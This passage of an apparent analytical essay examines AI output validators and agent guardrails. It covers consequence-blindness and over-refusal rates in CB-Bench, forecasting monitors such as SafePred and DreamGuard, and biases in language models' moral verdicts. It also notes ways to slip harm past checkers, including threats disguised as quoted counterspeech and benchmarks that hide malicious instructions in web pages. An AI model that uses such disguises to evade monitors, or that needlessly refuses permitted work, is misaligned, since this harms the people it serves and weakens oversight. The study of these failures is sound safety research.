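A claim is evidence of an innocent purpose only if innocent people make it more often than people who intend harm. Suppose ten of every 1,000 people who make a certain request intend harm, and all ten give an innocent reason. If only half of the other 990 give one, then ten of the 505 people who give a reason intend harm, which raises the proportion from 1% to about 2%. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their simulated users are honest, which real operators can't do.

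Facts that the operator has established deserve more weight than the user's claims. The property company knows from its login system that the person asking is a manager, and from its records that the tenant reported missing keys. When the operator has only the user's word, the assistant can often give an answer that serves the stated purpose and little else. The marketing student needs to know how brands imitate a celebrity's tone, which is of limited use to a fraudster. A validator can then judge whether the answer stays within that purpose without deciding whether the user is really a student.

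Long histories take a lot of computation to read. In a conversation of 100 exchanges, a validator that rereads everything after each exchange will read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 exchanges in total, while a checker that reads each exchange once will read 100. Software can store and reuse part of this work. Using a running summary takes even less computation, but whoever or whatever writes it has to guess which details will matter later, and might leave out a remark about a missing key.

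Conversation histories are also private. A validator with access to months of conversation would hold medical details, family quarrels and much else irrelevant to most verdicts, and the people most in need of protection may stop talking if they know a system is keeping a record. Acting on that record also raises privacy concerns. According to Briefly, OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. An operator could give the validator only the last few exchanges and open the longer history when a fast check finds cause for concern. However, this would miss the tenant's 84 polite letters unless the fast check also counted them.

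Even true and relevant context can mislead a checker. When Rozenfeld and colleagues added harmless chatter to harmful conversations, GPT-4 missed most of those that encouraged delusions. People can also repeat a slur or a false claim and disguise it as counterspeech by pretending to object to it, and Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their improved prompt might let some of this through. The instruction that stops a checker from blocking the letter quoting a former landlord would also help a manager disguise a threat by writing, "Other landlords would say 'we will change the locks on Friday'. I hope we never have to."

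## What it means to weigh consequences

To catch a threat disguised as reassurance, a validator has to consider how the letter would affect the tenant as well as how it reads.

### How a text sounds and what it could do

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) separate two kinds of risk in a request to a language model. Semantic risk is how dangerous the request sounds, given its wording and the background the user supplies. Outcome risk is the real-world harm that could follow if the model complied. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The examples below are adapted from Wu and colleagues' set about an ordinary door lock.

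| | High outcome risk | Low outcome risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High semantic risk** | Someone who plans to enter a stranger's flat asks how to pick the lock. | Someone who admits to picking neighbours' locks asks what the law says about owning the tools. |
| **Low semantic risk** | A trainee locksmith asks how to pick the same lock. | A criminology student asks the same legal question. |

The two people in each column ask the same question word for word, and only the background differs. In the top-left and bottom-right cells the two risks match, so a model that judges the request by its wording will get the right answer. In the other two cells it will get the wrong one, helping the supposed trainee in one and refusing the legal question in the other. Wu and colleagues call this failure consequence-blindness. They argue that it explains both successful jailbreaks and needless refusals, such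 as refusing to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

The same distinction applies to outputs. The polite letter that gives the tenant until Friday to leave has low semantic risk and high outcome risk, while a gory chapter of a novel is usually the opposite.

The trainee locksmith is a debatable case. If he is telling the truth, an answer would help him learn his trade, yet Wu and colleagues count answering him as a failure. They treat outcome risk as a property of the question alone, whereas in CASE-Bench the right verdict could depend on the setting. The two approaches are compatible if outcome risk means the damage the instructions could do, which is the same whoever asks. The trainee's background instead affects how likely he is to do that damage.

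### Testing for consequence-blindness

Wu and colleagues built CB-Bench to measure the problem. They chose 15 topics in areas such as biotechnology, finance and manufacturing, had GPT-4o write sets of four requests like the one above, and kept the best ten sets for each topic, for a total of 600 requests. They then tested 12 open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters.

They report two error rates. The first is how often a model answered a respectable-sounding user in sets where it refused the same question as an openly malicious request. The second is how often it refused a suspicious user in sets where it answered the harmless question from a respectable-sounding one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made the first error 84% of the time and the second 9%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly the opposite problem, at 18% and 65%. No model did well on both. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest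 rate for the first error, 17%, but made the second 46% of the time.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues had a larger model write 4,000 answers that reasoned about consequences, and trained two small models on them. For comparison, they also trained the small models on answers with ordinary safety reasoning, and on the same answers with the reasoning removed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Harmful question answered | Harmless question refused | Sum |
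|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 86.6 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 83.6 |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 69.9 |

The remedy greatly reduced harmful answers but doubled needless refusals. Adding the two error rates gives a rough idea of how much of this was real improvement, since a model that only became stricter would exchange one error for the other. Training on answers without reasoning did little more than make that exchange. Reasoning about consequences did better, but it beat ordinary safety reasoning by only 2.8 points on one error and 1.8 on the other. The second model, Mistral-7B, showed much the same pattern.

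Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations, using only requests in which the two risks matched. On the mismatched requests, it identified outcome risk almost perfectly from the model's middle layers. The activations therefore encoded the difference, even though the model's answers often did not reflect it. A checker that reads activations, as GAVEL does, might be able to use this information.

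CB-Bench tests whether models answer requests, so its error rates do not measure how well a separate validator would judge outputs. One advantage of a validator is that it can examine what the model wrote for the trainee locksmith.

### A rough measure of expected harm

Outcome risk leaves out how likely anyone is to use the text. A simple measure that includes this is

added harm = chance that someone acts on the output × rise in the chance of harm if they do × severity

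The middle term is an *increase* because some harm would happen even without the output. An output that repeats what locksmiths' manuals already contain adds less danger than one that reveals something new.

Suppose a user asks for a true-crime story, and the model writes a lurid passage about a strangling, with blood on the walls and a body in the cellar. Perhaps one reader in a million would act on it, and the passage would raise the chance of a death by one percentage point if they did. On a scale where a death counts as 100,

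0.000001 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.000001

Another user asks about a medicine that a doctor has prescribed. The model replies, "You can simply stop taking it today if you feel better." With some medicines, stopping abruptly can cause seizures or other serious reactions. Suppose one reader in five would follow the advice, it would raise their chance of a bad reaction by 30 percentage points, and the reaction has a severity of 10:

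0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6

The bland sentence of medical advice scores 600,000 times higher than the lurid passage from the story. A word list would rank them the other way round, because it might flag "strangled", "blood" and "body" in the story but nothing in the medical advice.

All six numbers are guesses, but the ranking doesn't depend on their accuracy. Even if each of the three figures for the medicine were ten times too high, the corrected result would be 0.0006, still 600 times the figure for the story. The measure is much less useful when two outputs' scores are within a factor of ten of each other, as they probably are in most difficult cases.

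An unlikely harm can still have a high score if it is severe enough. Suppose only one reader in ten million would act on a passage about a dangerous virus, but in that case the passage would raise the chance of a million deaths by ten percentage points. The score is 0.0000001 × 0.1 × 100,000,000 = 1, which is higher than the score for the medical advice. This is roughly why Anthropic could defend blocking almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, despite the many false alarms.

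The measure ignores the good an output does, which is lost when the operator blocks it. The crime story entertains somebody, and that easily outweighs a millionth of a point of harm. The medical reply could keep most of its value if the model rewrote it to tell the user to speak to the prescriber first. The measure also assumes that harm comes from people acting on the text, but a threat can harm the tenant as soon as she reads it. For threats and insults, the first term would have to be the chance that the recipient reads the message.

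### Winfield's consequence engine

A machine can sometimes simulate what would happen instead of guessing at such probabilities. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that tests each possible action before the robot moves. In the paper's introductory example, the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine gives each of them a danger score of 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision or 10 for a fall into the hole.

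| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. If every action leaves her equally safe, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Here it turns right and bumps into her because a collision is less dangerous than a fall, whereas under a rule against all collisions it would have let her fall.

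In the experiments, a marked square on the floor represented the hole, and a second robot that could not detect the square played the person. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The first robot intercepted the "person" and prevented the fall in every run.

Winfield and colleagues then added a second "person", also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the robot had time to save one, but sometimes it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, changed course and reached neither. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even an arbitrary choice would probably have saved one of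 them each time, if the robot had kept to it. The robot's forecasts were good enough, but it made a new decision every half second and had no mechanism for sticking to the previous one.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine for a simulated grid of 25 squares and used software to check every possible run. They proved that if the robot had detected a person in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell into the hole. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person, and then every action available to the robot ended badly.

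Accurate forecasts can also be used for bad ends. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had one humanoid robot help another, which again played a person, find the winning one of two buttons. Changing a single line of code made the helper take the winning button for itself, and a different change to the same line made it direct the "person" to the losing button. The robot made its predictions the same way throughout, and only the value it assigned to each outcome changed. They concluded that the risk of someone tampering with this code raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

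The engine worked partly because its world was simple. Its programmers had built the arena into the simulation, so the robot couldn't respond if the surroundings changed, and the "people" mostly travelled in straight lines. In an earlier paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2017), Vanderelst and Winfield describe the model of the human as potentially the hardest part to build. Predicting the consequences of a letter to a tenant is almost entirely a matter of predicting how people will react.

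### Forecasting an AI agent's actions

Software agents are an intermediate case because their actions have definite effects on files and accounts, but their surroundings are far more complicated than an arena with one hole. Some checkers assess only the present situation. *OSGuard* (2026), for example, examines the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated. *SeerGuard* (2026) also predicts the consequences of an action on a phone before the agent takes it.

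*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why prediction might help. An agent setting up a project upgrades the computer's main copy of Python, a programming language. The upgrade solves the immediate problem and looks harmless, but it breaks other services that depend on the old version. In SafePred, a language model predicts an action's immediate effect and its later effects on the task, and compares them with written policies. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and its plan.

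Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with policy rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a checker that does not forecast, reached 93% on both. The agent also completed more of its tasks with SafePred than with HarmonyGuard.

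The evidence that forecasting itself helps is weaker. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, which were SafePred's main target, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%. The percentages imply 44 such tasks, so the gain was three tasks. When Chen and colleagues had several checkers label single actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and the policy-reading model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 89.4%. The policy-reading model also had a lower false-positive rate than SafePred (2.5% against 4.5%). Much of SafePred's larger gains on whole tasks may therefore come from the advice it gives the agent.

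In *DreamGuard*, a small neural network keeps a numerical summary of the run so far, rather than a written one, and predicts how the proposed action would change it. The checker uses this prediction to score both the immediate danger and the danger that has been building up over several steps. For instance, an agent might find a confidential file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link, and each step could look routine. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of such gradual risks, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Each check took about 25 milliseconds. SafePred did badly on the same benchmark, flagging 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the harmless ones, and took more than seven seconds per check.

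DreamGuard had trained on other runs from SafetyDrift, and it did less well on other benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs with a false-positive rate of 29.4%, while AgentDoG-1.5, which does not forecast, caught 76.6% with a false-positive rate of 19.6%. A better test of forecasting is to remove it from DreamGuard and change nothing else. On a third benchmark, ASSE-Security, removing it lowered recall only slightly, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but raised the false-positive rate from 9.8% to 25.4%. In that test, at least, forecasting helped DreamGuard tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

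In the most thorough study, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. They tested agents based on four models, with and without a gate that blocked actions whose predicted consequences were dangerous. The table gives results without the gate and then with it. The first two columns are scores out of 100 for office-style digital tasks. The last is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

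| Agent's model | Safety, digital tasks | Completion, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer on the digital tasks, but only one did better on the household tasks. The gate also increased the text the models had to process, by a factor of about six on the digital tasks and three on the household ones. When the forecasts were instead advice that the agent could request, safety on the digital tasks fell slightly for two of the four models.

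Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts for the Qwen agent. Replacing the real predictions with irrelevant content raised its safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. When they fully inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 but completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so part of the apparent benefit of foresight may come from obstructing the agent. In another variant, the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in an isolated copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts, so accurate knowledge of the next step was not enough to keep the whole task safe.

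The forecasts also became less reliable for later steps. After the first step, several models identified a much smaller share of the risky steps, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were harmless.

### Forecasting from text

A validator that reads a letter or a medical answer has a harder job than any of these checkers. It has to predict what an unknown reader will do, and often what other people will do in response. It also gets little feedback. If someone stops taking a medicine on a model's advice and falls ill, the operator may never find out, so nobody can correct the estimate that let the advice through. People find it hard to judge such harm too. When three annotators rated the harmfulness of answers from CB-Bench on a five-point scale, their ratings all fell within one point of each other only 61% of the time. They agreed on whether an answer was a refusal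 84% of the time.

A defender of forecasting can reply that every checker relies on forecasts, even if they are unstated. Someone who puts "strangled" on a word list is predicting that texts with that word do more harm than others. An explicit estimate, such as the one-in-five figure for the medical advice, can also be wrong, but people can dispute it. It also only needs to be good enough to choose between passing, blocking, rewriting and escalating. This reply seems sound for cases as far apart as the crime story and the medicine. It is much weaker for the letter about a contractor who will "deal with" the tenant's belongings, because the answer depends on facts outside the text.

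### Wrongs that may do no harm

A second objection is that some acts seem wrong whatever their consequences, so better forecasts would not answer it. The letter to the tenant in flat 12 encourages her by mentioning her neighbour's cancer diagnosis. Even if she is comforted, agrees to a payment plan and tells nobody, and the neighbour never finds out, most people would say that the company has wronged the neighbour by breaking a confidence. Similarly, if the assistant tells a tenant that a repair is booked when it isn't, the lie seems wrong even if the boiler happens to start working again and the lie does her no harm. A validator that only added up expected harm might pass both messages.

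Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes determine whether an act is right, have two main replies. The first is that the forecast was too narrow, because a validator applies the same standard to every letter and the operator is therefore choosing a policy. If 10,000 letters each disclosed a neighbour's illness and one in a hundred disclosures was discovered, 100 people would learn that the company had betrayed them. Tenants would stop telling it about their illnesses, including those who needed more time to pay. A strict rule of confidentiality would then have better results than judging each disclosure separately. The second reply counts the betrayal itself as a harm, on the view that losing control of who knows her diagnosis is bad for the neighbour even if she never finds out about the disclosure.

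The argument from policy is strong in practice, because few companies can be sure of keeping a secret across thousands of letters. But it makes the wrong depend on the risk of discovery, so a company that was better at concealment would have less reason to be honest. Counting betrayal as a harm avoids this problem, but the validator must already have a standard that treats disclosure as a betrayal before it can assign a severity, and the forecast contributes very little to the verdict.

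Winfield chose a consequence-based approach partly for engineering reasons. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he says that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, and that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. Yet Arkin's governor had already combined duties and consequences by applying its prohibitions before it compared likely collateral damage.

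A validator could work in the same order, blocking lies and breaches of confidence outright and weighing consequences for everything else. Consequentialists could accept this design because they expect it to produce the best results, and their opponents could accept it because it respects duties. They would still have to agree on the exceptions. The message telling a paramedic about an unconscious patient's allergy also discloses medical information, and the obvious reason to allow it is a prediction that withholding it could harm the patient.

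## Whose ethics the validator applies, and how well it judges

The operator usually decides which exceptions a validator should allow, including the one for the paramedic, and writes them into a policy. The validator then only compares outputs with that policy, and it is debatable whether this is ethical evaluation.

### Applying a policy and judging right from wrong

On one view, the people who wrote the policy made the ethical judgments, and the model only applies them. OpenAI takes a similar view of the models that answer its users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. The company wants them to follow a chain of command, made up of its published rules and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result.

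Applying a policy takes more judgement than this view implies. For instance, to decide whether the letter about the contractor's visit is a threat, a model has to consider what the tenant would reasonably fear and whether the company has any right to make her fear it.

Still, a policy-reading model's verdicts can be no better than its policy. If the company's policy allowed letters that exaggerate a tenant's legal liability, a model that applied it perfectly would pass all of them and still score 100% on a test labeled according to that policy. Likewise, the accuracy figures for gpt-oss-safeguard on OpenAI's own policies measure only how well the model applies them.

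### One speech under three standards

An operator can give a validator a detailed policy or a list of values to balance, or ask it to work out what is right without any fixed text (open moral reasoning).

Suppose a novelist is writing about a lonely young man who joins a violent racist movement. She asks an AI assistant for the speech that wins him over, and wants it to be persuasive because a weak one would make him look foolish. The assistant writes 600 words blaming a real minority for the closure of the town's factory. The speech contains no slurs and no call to violence.

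| Standard | What the validator considers | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that forbids recruitment material for violent movements, even in fiction | Whether the speech is recruitment material | Block |
| The same policy with an exemption for fiction | Whether the speech belongs to a work of fiction | Pass |
| List of values, such as avoiding harm and respecting the user's intent | How much each value matters in this case | Rewrite, perhaps with an invented minority and interruptions from other characters |
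| Open moral reasoning | Anything that seems morally relevant | Pass, block or rewrite, depending on the moral theory |

Under a detailed policy, the decision depends on a few words, and the novelist can find out which ones. But a detailed policy can leave gaps. The six teen-safety policies that OpenAI released for developers in March 2026 cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None covers extremist propaganda, so a service that checked a teenager's short story against them alone might well let the speech through.

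A list of values covers more cases but gives less definite answers. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec is for models that answer users, but a validator could use the same list. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) says OpenAI made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

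In the novelist's case, intent and agency favour the speech. Harm and care count against it, because someone could take it out of the novel and use it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Neither description gives a way to weigh a novel against the risk to a minority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

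Open moral reasoning is the most flexible of the three. It could take into account, for instance, that the novel might teach readers to recognise a recruiter's methods. But on hard questions the verdict often depends on the moral theory, and so on whoever picks it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, had language-model personas answer 657 ambiguous dilemmas as followers of five different theories. Each dilemma had two versions that swapped which outcome would follow from doing nothing. In 218 dilemmas, a third of the total, at least one persona chose the same outcome in both versions while another chose the other outcome in both.

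### Who writes the standard and who may change it

| Standard | Who writes it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Teen-safety policies | OpenAI, with advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai | Any developer, for its own service |
| Model Spec | OpenAI | OpenAI; developers and users can override many defaults but not the firm limits |
| Kurishita's baseline | People, at first | Mainly a federation of AI agents, by vote |

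OpenAI published the teen-safety policies as open source and encourages developers to adapt, translate and extend them. Robbie Torney of the charity Common Sense Media says they help set "a meaningful safety floor", but any developer can weaken them for its own users. OpenAI also says the policies are less extensive than its internal ones, so a developer that adopts them unchanged may have weaker protections than OpenAI's own products.

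OpenAI keeps much tighter control of the Model Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, but OpenAI decides what to do with the answers. A small edit can also shift power from one party to another. Mowshowitz points out that only OpenAI could once alter the principle about controlling and communicating an action's side effects, whereas users can now override it. He regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

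The Spec also limits how far a model may substitute its own judgement for the user's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what they will later think as a decision they have already made. This limit works well when the user will bear most of the consequences. It helps less with the letter to the tenant, because the tenant would suffer most from instructions that someone else gave.

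In Kurishita's design, the federation would keep revising the baseline to reflect changing social norms. Its agents would also join human experts in giving feedback to train the validator, which Kurishita calls reinforcement learning from ethical feedback. The agents would therefore help judge the validator against a standard they wrote themselves. If they misread a change in public opinion, the validator would learn the same mistake and still receive good feedback.

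A company whose validator reasons without a fixed written standard may get slightly different ethics each time its supplier updates the model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. Proprietary models and open models with more than ten billion parameters were fairly close to human preferences, but a model's tendencies varied between versions, and updates did not necessarily bring it closer to those preferences.

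### Eleven theories and one average

An operator that can't settle on one moral theory might use several. In *MTEST11*, a 2026 technical report from Kent State University, Khan and Prithula rate proposals under eleven theories, on a scale from +3 to −3. The rater first checks whether the proposal directly supports (+3) or violates (−3) the theory's norms. If it does neither, the rater checks whether it would lead to something that supports or violates them (+2 or −2), and then whether it would do so only under certain conditions (+1 or −1). If none of these applies, the score is 0.

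Khan and Prithula applied this to fourteen proposals about governing AI rather than to AI outputs, but a validator could use the same scale. For the proposal that the AI industry should regulate itself, they give two sets of ratings, one with an explanation for each score and one in a summary table. The averages in the last row are calculated from their ratings.

| Theory | Explained ratings | Summary ratings |
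|---|---|---|
| Existentialist ethics | +2 | +2 |
| Utilitarianism | +1 | +1 |
| Natural law | +1 | +1 |
| Pragmatism | +1 | +1 |
| Virtue ethics | +1 | +2 |
| Deontology | −1 | +1 |
| Ethics of care | −1 | +1 |
| Social contract theory | −1 | −3 |
| Rights-based ethics | −2 | −3 |
| Environmental ethics | −2 | +1 |
| Rawlsian justice | −3 | −3 |
| **Average** | **−0.4** | **+0.1** |

The explained ratings range from clear support to outright opposition, and the opposition comes from the theory that gives the most weight to the worst-off. Their average is near zero, which looks like indifference and hides that objection, just as averaging a validator's value modules hid the breach of privacy.

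The ratings are also unstable. Six of the eleven differ between the two sets, enough to change the average from opposition to support. Khan and Prithula acknowledge that their analysis reflects only one possible interpretation of the theories. The average also depends on which theories are included. Rawlsian justice and social contract theory both concern fairness. Khan and Prithula intended this overlap, but it makes a plain average count fairness twice. Removing one of the two theories would raise the score for self-regulation without any new evidence about it.

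### Moral judgement by language models

The best-known early attempt to build a machine that gives moral verdicts was Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgements about everyday situations. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was okay, and that killing one to please your child was wrong. Human evaluators accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, then the leading language model, when GPT-3 was given no examples to follow. But when the team put Delphi online, users found that it would approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Delphi had learned from examples, much as a trained classifier does, and a pleasant-sounding phrase could lead it to the wrong verdict.

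Later general-purpose models needed no such training to discuss ethics fluently. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether the models' verdicts were consistent in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes the four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans from a representative sample, on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant the opposite.

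Both biases persisted in a second study, with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from the internet forum Reddit. In the last study, which looked for the cause, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without this tuning did not. The tuning, which is meant to make models behave well, may have introduced them.

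The wording of the question could decide a validator's verdict. A model that leans towards "no" will block too much if the operator asks "Is this letter acceptable?" and let too much through if the operator asks "Should the system block this letter?" The effect of a preference for inaction would also depend on whether the system releases or holds an output when the validator does nothing. Cheung and colleagues studied advice on dilemmas, so the size of these effects on a validator is unknown.

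Two studies from 2026 update these findings. Lee and colleagues measured the preference for inaction with paired questions. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. One version asks whether you will have the friend do it, and the other asks whether you will stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer. On the 218 dilemmas that divided the five theories, Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to both 55% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6%. Within each of three model families, the larger model did so less often (11% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 8B). Gemini chose to act in both versions 23% of the time. Most of the eight models were small or already old by 2026, and these dilemmas tend to bring out the bias toward inaction. The average rate of answering "no" to both was 30% on these dilemmas, but 17% on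 random samples from the full set.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas. He varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels separately, and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to +1. Every configuration had at least one bias, but several different biases had replaced the general one towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a combined bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, seemed nearly unbiased in the usual test (−0.08). But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whichever way the question was framed. A validator with this bias would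 tend to agree whether it was asked if a letter was acceptable or if it was harmful.

Huang describes the effect with a formula:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) ÷ s))

Here p is the chance that the model endorses one of the two courses of action, and θ is how strongly it favours that course when it rates both on a graded scale. The wording pushes the model towards or away from the course by m, and s is larger when the model is less decisive. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a model with a strong view (θ = 0.8) has a p above 99% under either wording. In a close case (θ = 0.1), p is 95% under one wording and 27% under the other. On this account, wording mostly changes the verdict in close cases.

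Huang also found a partial remedy. When the models stated their decisions in ordinary prose and a separate model recorded them, the results agreed well with the graded ratings (median correlation 0.87). An operator could do the same, or ask every question in both directions and escalate the output if the answers conflict. Labels also need checking. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements.

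None of these studies examines whether a model reasons well. *MoReBench* (2025) does, using 1,000 moral scenarios. For each one, a specialist in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, such as naming a person whom the decision would affect, and a second specialist reviewed them. A language model then checked the written reasoning of 14 models against the criteria for 500 of the scenarios. These are the average shares of criteria that the models satisfied:

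| Aspect of the reasoning | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Sets out its reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helps the person to decide | 50.1% |
| Weighs the considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The low score for weighing matters most, because a validator with a list of values mainly weighs those values. The models also applied some theories better than others, scoring 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism but only 58.0% for virtue ethics. An operator that told a validator to judge by virtue ethics would probably get poorer reasoning.

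The scores should be read with some caution. Longer reasoning meets more criteria, which may be why several small models outscored larger ones from the same company. For many commercial models, only a summary of the reasoning was available to score, which may partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26.9% for weighing. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and their successors may well do better. But the scores barely correlated with results in mathematics or coding, so progress in those fields is weak evidence of progress in moral reasoning.

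### Reasonable disagreement

Sceptics can object that none of these tests can measure a validator's accuracy, because reasonable people disagree about ethics and so no verdict is correct. Thoughtful readers would certainly disagree about the novelist's speech.

But disagreement alone doesn't show that every answer is equally good. Jurors disagree about whether a defendant is guilty, and some of them are mistaken. Reasoning can also be better or worse even when the right conclusion is unsettled. To test its criteria, *MoReBench* had experts write careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but an operator could plausibly grade a validator's reasoning without first deciding which conclusion is right.

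There is little disagreement about many harmful outputs. Almost nobody would defend a threat to seize a tenant's belongings without legal authority, or a chatbot that tells patients to stop a medicine abruptly when doing so could cause seizures. Research on machine ethics makes disagreement look more common than it is, because researchers choose dilemmas for their difficulty. Lee and colleagues, for example, started with scenarios that an earlier benchmark had classed as highly ambiguous. A machine can still misjudge cases on which people agree, as Delphi's verdict on genocide showed, but that agreement provides a standard for judging its answer wrong.

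This reply helps validators less than it first seems to, because a word list or a trained classifier can already catch many uncontested harms, such as slurs and explicit threats. The case for a validator is strongest when a harm is hard to detect but easy to condemn once understood, like the polite threat to the tenant. With the extremist speech, people can fully understand the case and still disagree, so the operator has to choose a rule. Publishing that rule and letting the novelist appeal would be more honest than presenting the verdict as something the validator discovered.

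## Whether validators catch harms that simpler filters miss

The claim that validators catch harms that simpler filters miss, such as the polite threat to the tenant, depends on three premises:

1. Some harmful outputs contain no word or condition that a simple filter could look for.
2. A language-model checker recognises these outputs as harmful.
3. It does so without an intolerable rise in false alarms.

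Nguyen and colleagues claim that validators catch harms that simpler filters miss, but their survey includes no test that applies both a simple filter and a language model to the same texts. Such tests are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from research on hate speech and jailbreaks, and much of it concerns text written by people rather than by AI models.

### Harm without tell-tale words

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech detectors. To find out what detectors get wrong, they interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They then wrote 29 groups of texts, 18 of them hateful and 11 harmless but similar in wording. They discarded any text if fewer than four of five annotators agreed with its label.

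One group contains implicit hate, such as a statement that members of a minority "belong in a zoo", which has no slur or swear word for a filter to find. The table gives the share of texts that each of three checkers classified correctly in six of the groups. SiftNinja is a commercial moderation tool, and Röttger and colleagues trained the classifier in the last column on tweets.

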